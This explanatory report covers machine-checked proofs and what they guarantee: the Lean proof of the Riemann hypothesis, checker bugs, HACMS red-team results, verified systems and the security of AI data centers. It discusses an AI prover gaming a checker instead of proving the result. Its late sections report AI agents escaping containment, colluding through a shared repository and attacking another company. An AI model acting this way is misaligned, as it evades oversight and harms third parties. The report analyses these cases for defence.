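The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at some well-known points and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

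No one could have read that in a day, but a day was enough to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of November 21, certifies the proof as correct on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
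- The theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accept the exported proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems, including the corresponding result for a larger family of functions, and that six checkers accepted it.

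A proof that people can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet fully understand why, and DARPA said it wanted that kind of understanding.

### Why the author doesn't matter

Lean's checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a finished proof. Its developers call it the kernel, although it has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

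```
theorem reorder (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement, which comes before `:=`, is that for any two propositions *p* and *q*, if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*", then "*q* and *p*" holds. The proof follows `:=`. `h.2` is the second half of *h*, which proves *q*, and `h.1` is the first half, which proves *p*. The angle brackets combine the two in that order.

The checker compares each piece with what the statement requires in that position. If an AI had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the checker would find a proof of *p* where it needed a proof of *q* and reject the theorem. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the line, how confident the author sounded or how many earlier attempts failed. The checker treats the Riemann proof the same way, although that proof is far longer.

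A reader who accepts the result must still trust the checker, the axioms the proof starts from, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one. In software terms, these are part of the proof's trusted computing base.

The axioms are the easiest of these to inspect. An author could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow a proof to treat two statements that imply each other as equal, to choose an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat related objects as a single object. Ordinary mathematics uses all three constantly.

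Other formal proofs assume more. Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, extended Alpöge's method to another class of functions nine days after the original announcement. The argument uses three results from the literature, and the Lean proof covers only the deduction from them, so the checker would not detect a mistake in the results themselves. This is reasonable as long as readers know about the assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers, recommends entering earlier results as clearly labeled axioms with links to their sources.

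### Bugs in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's checker accepted it because of a programming mistake. Nanoda, a separate checker that people use as a second opinion, also accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the false proof happened to exploit both. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a report that isolated the problem. The bug in nanoda was already fixed, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old.

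Experts drew different lessons from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main checker had missed. He would rather make the trusted core smaller by deriving complicated features from a few simple rules instead of building them in. De Moura, who created Lean, replies in effect that fooling two checkers took two separate bugs. OpenAI then helped search Lean's checker for more bugs, using an AI specialized in security, and the second checker, nanoda, caught all the bugs this search found. That supports de Moura on the value of a second checker, although people had gone looking for these bugs. Paulson's argument for a smaller core doesn't depend on whether second checkers are useful, and he admits that Isabelle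 has had such bugs too.

Lean can also have flaws outside its checker. In September, Trail of Bits, with the help of an AI model, found one in a routine for handling text. It affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that Alpöge's proof uses, so it matters that people also checked an exported copy of the proof with programs that don't share Lean's code. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, which a malicious author could use to try to tamper with the computer doing the check. The exported file contains nothing that runs, so checking it avoids this risk.

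Lean now comes with more protection against such failures. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with several independent checkers inside a sandbox, which limits what the project's code can do to the computer. One of the checkers, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under human supervision.

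This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche. But for a false theorem to pass both checkers, the official checker would need a bug that invalidates that proof, and con-leche would need a bug that makes it accept the same false theorem. Con-leche also depends on the compiler that turned it into a working program, so its developers made a second version in Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that this version follows the same method.

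These precautions treat the author of a proof as an attacker, because an AI under pressure to produce an accepted proof might look for a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But current models can find such bugs, so the precautions seem justified.

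Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with help from Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. Both published their files and instructions, and others repeated the checks, so any result the agent misreported would have been easy to expose.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker cannot detect that a statement means something other than what its author intended. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

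People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the translator wrote that for every *n* ≥ 3 there exist positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 proves this, since 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Lean would accept the one-line proof, which has nothing to do with Fermat's problem. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), a paper on autoformalization, warns that users may trust a statement because it compiles, without checking that it still means the same as the original.

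The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. For every complex number *s*, if

- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* ≠ 1,

then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The second condition excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it has *n* + 1 instead of *n* because Lean counts from 0. The third excludes the one point where the usual zeta function has no value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year and a half before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

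Few new results have such a simple statement ready in advance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is decent but falls well short of proving the definitions correct.

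Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main result had been checked. Lean seems to help when it covers the right theorem. Three of the papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

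Automatic comparison is a good safeguard against substitution. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a tool confirms that the finished proof is of exactly that statement. A person still has to read the separate file. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but fear that rushing it would cause lasting damage. One reason to be careful is that a mistake in a shared definition affects every later theorem that uses it.

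### Why software security is harder

DARPA told applicants that its mathematics program, expMath, would not consider software verification, even in evaluations. However, the call for proposals listed cybersecurity among the fields that better mathematics might eventually help.

Pure mathematics is an easier setting for machine-checked proof than software because its theorems make no claims about the physical world. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would need no assumptions about a processor, a user or a radio link. It would hold as long as the theorem was stated correctly and the axioms and checker were sound. Proofs about software, including those for seL4, also depend on how the hardware behaves.

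Mathematicians also agree on their definitions to an unusual degree. Everyone who works on the zeta function, for example, uses the same fixed definition. Software requirements, however, are often new, vague or disputed, and people have to revise them when the program changes, even if AI can then redo the proofs.

A security statement such as "no attacker can make the drone leave its permitted area" has to describe everything an attacker might do and how the drone would respond. The geofence violation in HACMS came from a weakness in the requirement, not in the proof, so a better proof checker would not have prevented it.

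## How much the attack tests prove

DARPA's attack tests were the main check on the assumptions behind the proofs. Their results are hard to combine, because the attackers' access and time varied, and some of the people reporting the results had built the systems.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Guarantee | What attackers knew and could reach | Time | What they found | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
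| HACMS vehicles before any changes, 2013 | None | All documents and source code; the whole vehicle | 6 weeks | Serious flaws in every vehicle | Fisher and colleagues |
| HACMS quadcopter, Phase 1 | Memory safety; only valid messages take effect | Documents and source code; wireless link only | 6 weeks | No way in | Fisher and colleagues |
| HACMS aircraft, Phase 2 | Separate partitions | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition | 6 weeks | No way in, and no way out of the partition | Fisher and colleagues |
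| HACMS final vehicles, 2017 | The same, plus a geofence | Full knowledge of the design | Not stated | A geofence violation, crashes into obstacles, weak communications | Draper Laboratory |
| FETT, 2020 | Protection against seven classes of weakness | Remote access, with programs of their own | 13,000 hours in total | 10 vulnerabilities, 7 of them critical | DARPA |
| DEF CON quadcopter, 2021 | As for HACMS | Public source code; access not stated | Not stated | No way in | DARPA, seL4 developers |
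| Army MRZR vehicle, 2025 | No action without the operator's approval | Not stated | Not stated | A break-in, but no unapproved action | Mills and colleagues |
| Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | None | Opponents' compiled programs | 9 hours | Flaws in 20 of 82 services | Organizers and teams |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | None | Source code | 143 hours | 54 of 63 planted flaws | Organizers and teams |

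None of these results shows an attacker defeating a property within the scope of its proof. Attackers succeeded where a requirement was too weak, as with the geofence, or where a design relied on flawed firmware.

The 2013 baseline makes the later HACMS results much more informative. The red team had broken into every original vehicle with the same documents and the same amount of time, six weeks, so a general lack of skill or time can't explain why it later failed. The DEF CON challenge had no such baseline.

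The AI Cyber Challenge's organizers had planted the flaws, so they could calculate that the systems missed 14% of them, but nobody knows how many flaws remained in the HACMS vehicles.

### What 1,300 hours per finding means

FETT's attackers together spent an average of 1,300 hours for each vulnerability they found, which is more than seven months of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The 580 participants spent an average of only 22 hours each. The 1,300-hour average gives a rough idea of how long attackers may work without finding anything.

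Suppose five people had attacked the HACMS quadcopter full time for six weeks, which makes 1,200 hours. Suppose also that the quadcopter was as weak as the FETT designs were on average, and that findings came at random at the FETT rate. The chance of finding nothing would be

e^(−1,200/1,300) ≈ 40%.

Six weeks without a finding would therefore be unsurprising even for a system with critical flaws. Professionals with the source code probably work faster than freelancers, which would lower the 40%. But attackers tend to find the easy flaws first, so the rate of findings should fall over time.

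### What three failed attempts can show

HACMS had three phases, and no published account describes attackers taking over a re-engineered aircraft in any of them. If each phase is an independent trial in which the red team has the same chance *p* of breaking in, the chance that it fails all three times is (1 − *p*)³. When *p* is 63%, this is 0.37³, or about 5%, so 63% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. Three failures are therefore good evidence against a break-in chance above 63%, but weak evidence against any lower chance.

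| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

To get the bound down to 5%, DARPA would have needed 59 failed assessments. At six weeks each, they would take almost seven years.

Even the count of three trials is generous, because Fisher and colleagues describe two six-week assessments without a break-in and, for Phase 3, only a demonstration of prepared attacks. With two trials, the upper bound on the chance of a break-in is 78%. If the geofence violation counts as a break-in, the red team succeeded once in three trials, and the bound rises to 86%.

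### Why attackers are not like coin tosses

The formula treats assessments as independent trials with the same odds. That suits parts that fail at random, and Fisher and colleagues note that the safety-critical software industry has traditionally reasoned about failures this way. But security analysts have to assume an intelligent, informed adversary who can drive a system into the states where it fails.

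The HACMS red team learned from each round, so its later failures are stronger evidence of security than the formula implies. But the builders also learned, and they changed the vehicles between rounds, so the three trials tested three different systems.

The same team also brought the same habits to every round, so if it missed a kind of attack in the first, it may well have missed it in the third. Suppose a vehicle has a 1 in 2 chance of having a serious flaw, and the red team has a 1 in 2 chance of finding such a flaw in one assessment. If the assessments are independent, three failures to find one leave a 1 in 9 chance that the flaw is there. If the team would find the flaw either every time or never, the chance is 1 in 3 after the first failure and stays there after the second and third.

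An attack that works on one drone will probably work on 1,000 identical drones, so their risks are not independent. Other attackers can often reuse it too. Fisher and colleagues cite a count of about 8,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2012, more than 42% of which had publicly available exploits. They also mention the Phoenix Exploit Kit of 2010, which packaged exploits for ten vulnerabilities for buyers who could not have written the attacks themselves.

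Most of the evidence for the system's security therefore has to come from the proof. The seL4 integrity theorem covers every program an attacker could run in the Linux partition, while the red team could try only a few of them in six weeks. According to Fisher and colleagues, the HACMS researchers gave the red team administrator rights knowing that seL4's separation properties would keep it inside the partition.

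The in-flight attack was still worth carrying out. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes it as a way to find missed assumptions and problems at the interfaces between components.

### A verified compiler against random programs

Researchers outside DARPA's programs have tested verified software with better comparisons than any red team had. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority's probably had a bug.

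"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing, during which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For the commercial compilers, a few hours of testing were enough to find both kinds of error.

CompCert, the verified compiler, had bugs too. One involved the expression −1 <= (1 && *x*). In C, the part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should give 1, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the unverified part that prepares the source code for the later stages.

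Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction stores a memory offset in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert generated one with an offset of −44,432. The model lacked this limit because the developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch any number out of range, as it did in this case.

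Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in the verified middle of CompCert, which rearranges programs to make them faster, and found none. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in this part. CompCert's main developer responded to their bug reports by extending the proof to some of the trickier number conversions in the front end. Fisher and colleagues later wrote that the developers had fixed and verified the front end.

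The Csmith result is stronger evidence than a failed break-in, because the same test found errors in every other compiler it was run on. But the test doesn't cover all of C, because Csmith produced no programs that used text strings, decimal fractions or memory requested while running.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that have to agree on the same data even if some crash or messages get lost. The rules for reaching agreement, called protocols, are known to be hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. DARPA paid for part of the study. The researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated, reordered and interrupted network messages and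 disk operations.

They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A specially written request made a Verdi server carry out extra commands |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success after the program searching for the proof had crashed |

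None of the 16 bugs was in the verified systems' protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But one would expect a difference in protocol bugs, since the proofs covered the protocols.

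The bugs outside the protocols were serious. Nine of the 11 in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and others lost data. To show the weakness in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognized repeated requests, and it still passed verification. A bank that relied on such a system could process the same payment twice even though the software had been proved to meet its specification.

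One of the Verdi bugs is hard to classify as outside the proof, because it was in a function that Verdi had generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed another server. The function computed the right answer, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed.

By the time the study appeared, the developers had fixed five of the 16 bugs, one only partly, and had agreed to a patch for a sixth. They confirmed most of the others. IronFleet's developers disagreed that their specification was wrong, because they defined the required property differently, but they added a comment to the code explaining what the specification left out.

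Fonseca and colleagues attribute the verified parts' good record to redundancy. A coding mistake is enough to make ordinary software violate its intended requirement, but a verified component does so only if somebody also makes a matching mistake in the specification or the verification tool.

### Leaks through timing

The proof that seL4 keeps one partition's data secret from another does not cover leaks through timing. Suppose a cryptographic component reads one of two places in memory, depending on a bit of its key. The processor keeps a copy of what it has just read in its cache, a small, fast memory that several partitions may share. A program in another partition can time its own reads to work out which part of the cache has changed, and so learn that bit of the key without receiving a message from the component or reading its memory.

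*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that designers have to deal with timing channels by other means, and cites a 2014 study of several of them by researchers close to seL4. The problem grew in January 2018, nine months after HACMS's final demonstration, when researchers made public the Meltdown and Spectre attacks on processors. HACMS had assumed that processors worked correctly.

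Developers can remove some of these leaks in software and prove that they have done so. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 deployed systems that have been verified. One is HACL*, a cryptographic library whose proofs show that secrets never determine which branch the code takes or which memory address it reads. This would prevent the leak in the example above. Huang and colleagues note that it does not stop an attacker who measures the processor's power consumption. The library also depends on the correctness of the verifier and of the compilers that turn its code into a working program.

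### What AI has found so far

AI models are now good enough at finding flaws to test verified code much more rigorously. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them mistakes in how programmers had implemented an algorithm. A proof of functional correctness is meant to exclude such mistakes, but Anthropic does not specify whether any of the affected code had such a proof, so the finding doesn't show how well verified libraries withstand attacks that use AI.

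The evidence from proof tools is clearer. AI helped find bugs in Lean's checker and in its routine for handling text, both of which people had trusted without a proof. The SSH code that an AI agent wrote and verified had inputs in the wrong order, a mistake that no specification covered. These flaws were all outside the proofs, like most of the bugs in the compiler and the distributed systems. But these are only a handful of cases, and they mostly concern the tools rather than verified products such as seL4.

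### Cryptography and assumptions that age

The argument for the quadcopter's security assumed that its cryptography was strong and that nobody could guess the key. Even a proof about cryptographic code usually needs a similar assumption. Appel (2016), in *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, describes a machine-checked proof about HMAC, a method for authenticating messages with a secret key. It shows that an attacker with limited computing power and no key can't tell the output of the compiled HMAC code from random numbers. The proof assumes that a central step of the algorithm behaves much like a random function. Appel writes that nobody knows how to prove this, although cryptographers generally accept it.

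In July 2026, Anthropic published two results that show how quickly such judgments can change. The more practical one concerns HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when Claude found a much faster attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

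The other result speeds up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the attack is completely impractical even against that. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) suggests that machine-checked proofs could help with claims like this, but experts would often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

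On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies support a faster move to them.

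The companies add that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." Any proof that assumed the affected methods were secure has therefore always rested on a false assumption. The announcement does not establish that the HACMS aircraft used any of those methods. If they did, an attacker who could work out the key from recorded radio traffic, or forge a command without it, would count as an authorized operator under their design, and the geofence would be the main remaining limit.

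The argument for leaving the helicopter's network component without a proof also relied on encryption, so two defenses that look separate on a diagram would fail together if the encryption were broken.

The design makes repairs easier. On the quadcopter, cryptography has its own component, so engineers can replace it without redoing the kernel's proofs. Putting the replacement into service may take longer. Testing alone can take 12 to 18 months for a software upgrade on an older weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

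### Knowing where to look

Critics can fairly object that a proof with many assumptions only moves the weak point elsewhere. The seL4 researchers argue in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that this is still useful, because verification makes the assumptions explicit. Developers can then focus reviews and tests on whether those assumptions hold and on the critical code that has no proof.

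Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems supports the view that verification narrows where testers need to look. The bugs were in code and specifications that typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The tests they built, aimed mainly at those places, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. For an unverified system of the same size, testers would have had to search all of the code.

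The reply works less well for assumptions that nobody wrote down. Verdi's developers had not listed "the server never runs out of memory for this function" as a condition of their proof, and the tests did not detect that bug. Ordinary testing also can't do much about a mathematical assumption, which may look sound for decades until someone finds a way to break it. Owners of verified systems need to keep a list of their assumptions and recheck it when research changes, even if the code hasn't.

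## Protecting the computers that run advanced AI

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards, so a data center has to keep outside attackers away from them. Many data centers also run AI agents, which write and execute code to carry out tasks, and that code may do things nobody intended. The HACMS program dealt with both problems on a smaller scale by keeping attackers out of a drone and containing hostile software already on board.

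### Security levels for model weights

The research organization RAND defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, one at SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 ways to attack in RAND's report, grouped into nine categories. The categories include running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials, and a verified kernel mainly helps against the first.

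The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, has drafted a standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who can spend years and up to $1 billion. None of DARPA's published tests came close to that. The FETT participants worked 13,000 hours in total, which 1,000 people would complete in under two working days.

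The draft puts everything on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the machines that work directly with the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

If the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the limit is 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) per second, copying them out over the network would take 10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The same limit allows roughly 17,000 English words per second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. That fits the draft's main use case, a company whose models increasingly do AI research in-house.

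The limit would hold even if an attacker controlled every program in the enclave. But it doesn't protect small secrets, since a one-megabyte document could leave in ten seconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model.

### How an AI cluster differs from a drone

The closest precedent for untrusted software inside the boundary is the HACMS test in which attackers had administrator rights in one partition and could not get out. Anyone who rents a virtual machine from a cloud company starts from a similar position, because they can run any program in it. So does an AI agent with permission to run code. The seL4 theorems would cover the agent as they covered the red team, whatever code it ran.

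But an AI cluster differs from a drone in ways that limit the comparison:

- Software: seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while Linux, the drivers and the orchestration software that assigns work to machines have millions. By the cost formula based on seL4, verifying a single program of one million lines would take 20 × 100² = 200,000 person-years. Even the sixteenfold saving seen with xv6 would leave 12,500.
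- Accelerators: these chips do most of a model's calculations and have to hold data unencrypted while they work. Much of their firmware is proprietary, so the data center's owner can't verify it. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the computer's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues.
- Shared hardware: several users' programs may run on one machine, and the seL4 proofs do not cover leaks through timing.
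- Networks: the drone accepted only a few kinds of short message, which a small program could check. The links inside one of Nvidia's Rubin racks carry 260 terabytes per second, by VentureBeat's figures, so a terabyte of weights could cross them in about 4 milliseconds.
- Staff: HACMS trusted its authorized operators and mostly excluded physical attacks. A data center has many engineers, technicians and contractors who need access.

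The HACMS result therefore carries over best to the thin layer of software that separates virtual machines on one computer.

### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built such a layer, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and put it into commercial use. All access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices goes through it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names seL4 as one of the engine's inspirations. AWS planned for proofs from the start and wrote the engine in Rust, using only the Rust features it could reason about formally.

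The AWS team used Isabelle to prove that the verified operations match their specification. It also proved integrity and confidentiality between virtual machines, except for information that the specification allows out. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference.

The formal proofs for Nitro, the AWS hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), so far cover only part of one component, the isolation engine. They cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* is therefore generous in calling Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

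Chong and colleagues list PCI device management among the parts that still need to be verified. This gap is particularly important for AI because accelerators usually connect to a computer as PCI devices.

The engine runs on computers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. AWS promotes these processors for coordinating AI agents, according to Futurum Group's *AWS Graviton5 Reframes the CPU as Agentic AI Infrastructure*. The code an agent writes usually runs on ordinary processors, while the model runs on accelerators, so for now the proofs are more useful for containing agents than for protecting the model's weights.

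AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Its announcements don't describe an attack test like the one in HACMS. Such a test would be a useful check on the assumptions about devices and hardware.

### Proposals for whole data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that would run only finished models. As on the HACMS aircraft, strict partitions would separate the parts of the system. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, would control some connections, and the protocols for exchanges between partitions would have formal proofs.

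The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Fixed software makes verification much easier, but it would seriously hinder work in a research cluster, where engineers change the code all the time.

RAND says that companies can build these centers today with proven technologies, but Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial accelerator chips still fall short of what SL5 requires. Both could be right if a building's physical isolation makes up for what the chips lack. RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping, and a prototype would be the best way to test whether isolation is enough.

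Confidential computing is an existing form of hardware protection in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area and can prove to others what code is running there. The security company Irregular worked with Anthropic on principles for running AI models this way and considers confidential computing a promising part of a system for protecting model weights. For SL5, the accelerator itself would have to block the main processor from accessing its memory. Chip designers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them well before buying the chips. CHERI could limit the damage from memory errors on the main processors, but few computers with it are available.

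A smaller project, HighVoltage, tests whether AI can make it practical to verify code already in use. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the project targets about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software in the Linux kernel that encrypts network connections. These lines handle the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Galois, working in Rocq, and the AI company Math Inc., working in Lean, each aim to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. If they fail, the project will document why.

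Verifying 1,200 lines would take only about 0.3 person-years by the seL4 formula, so success would be modest in scale. But nobody designed this code for verification, which makes it a fairer test than a program written to be proved correct.

The United States government is also working on guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST, analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL5 Task Force has begun to prototype mock data centers with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program.

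| Project | Scope | Funding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Whole data centers, including staff and suppliers | Nonprofit | First draft; mock data centers in progress |
| RAND's inference centers | Buildings that run finished models | RAND's income and donations | Proposal |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Separation of virtual machines | AWS | In commercial use; proofs cover part of it |
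| HighVoltage | 1,200 lines of WireGuard | RAND | No result announced |
| NIST guidance | Threats and gaps in AI data centers | US government | First public draft |

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that important defenses against state attackers remain underfunded and suggests DARPA-style programs to develop them. Its priorities include protecting AI chips against leaks through side effects such as timing, and securing the hardware supply chain.

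### The boundaries that failed in 2026

AI agents crossed the boundaries meant to contain them several times in 2026, but none of the known failures was caused by a kernel flaw. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in four incidents, after a misconfiguration left cybersecurity tests connected to the internet.

The boundary that failed in those incidents was a network setting. A verified kernel would not have helped by itself, because it would have let through any traffic its policy allowed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been offline as intended.

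*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other communicated through a shared software repository and attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR notes that the repository was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. The agents could leave messages in it with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. A kernel would have allowed these messages, however well it separated the agents' memory, because the agents were permitted to use the repository.

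HACMS's design tools might have been more useful than its kernel. Resolute, for example, could check a claim that no path leads from a test to the internet or from one agent to another. But it would have caught these two problems only if the engineers had modeled the repository and the network settings, and if the real configuration had matched the model. HACMS and CASE generated configurations from the model so that the two would match.

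Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which a Claude model used internet access to take unauthorized actions. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model that access, so no boundary failed.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. That is a fair reading of these cases, but they are weaker evidence about a state's hackers, who would keep looking for software flaws once the settings were correct.

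### Software flaws, staff and supply chains

Some supporters of verification overstate what HACMS achieved. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) calls the quadcopter's software "unbreakable", although the red team's final report described vulnerabilities that remained in the finished vehicles.

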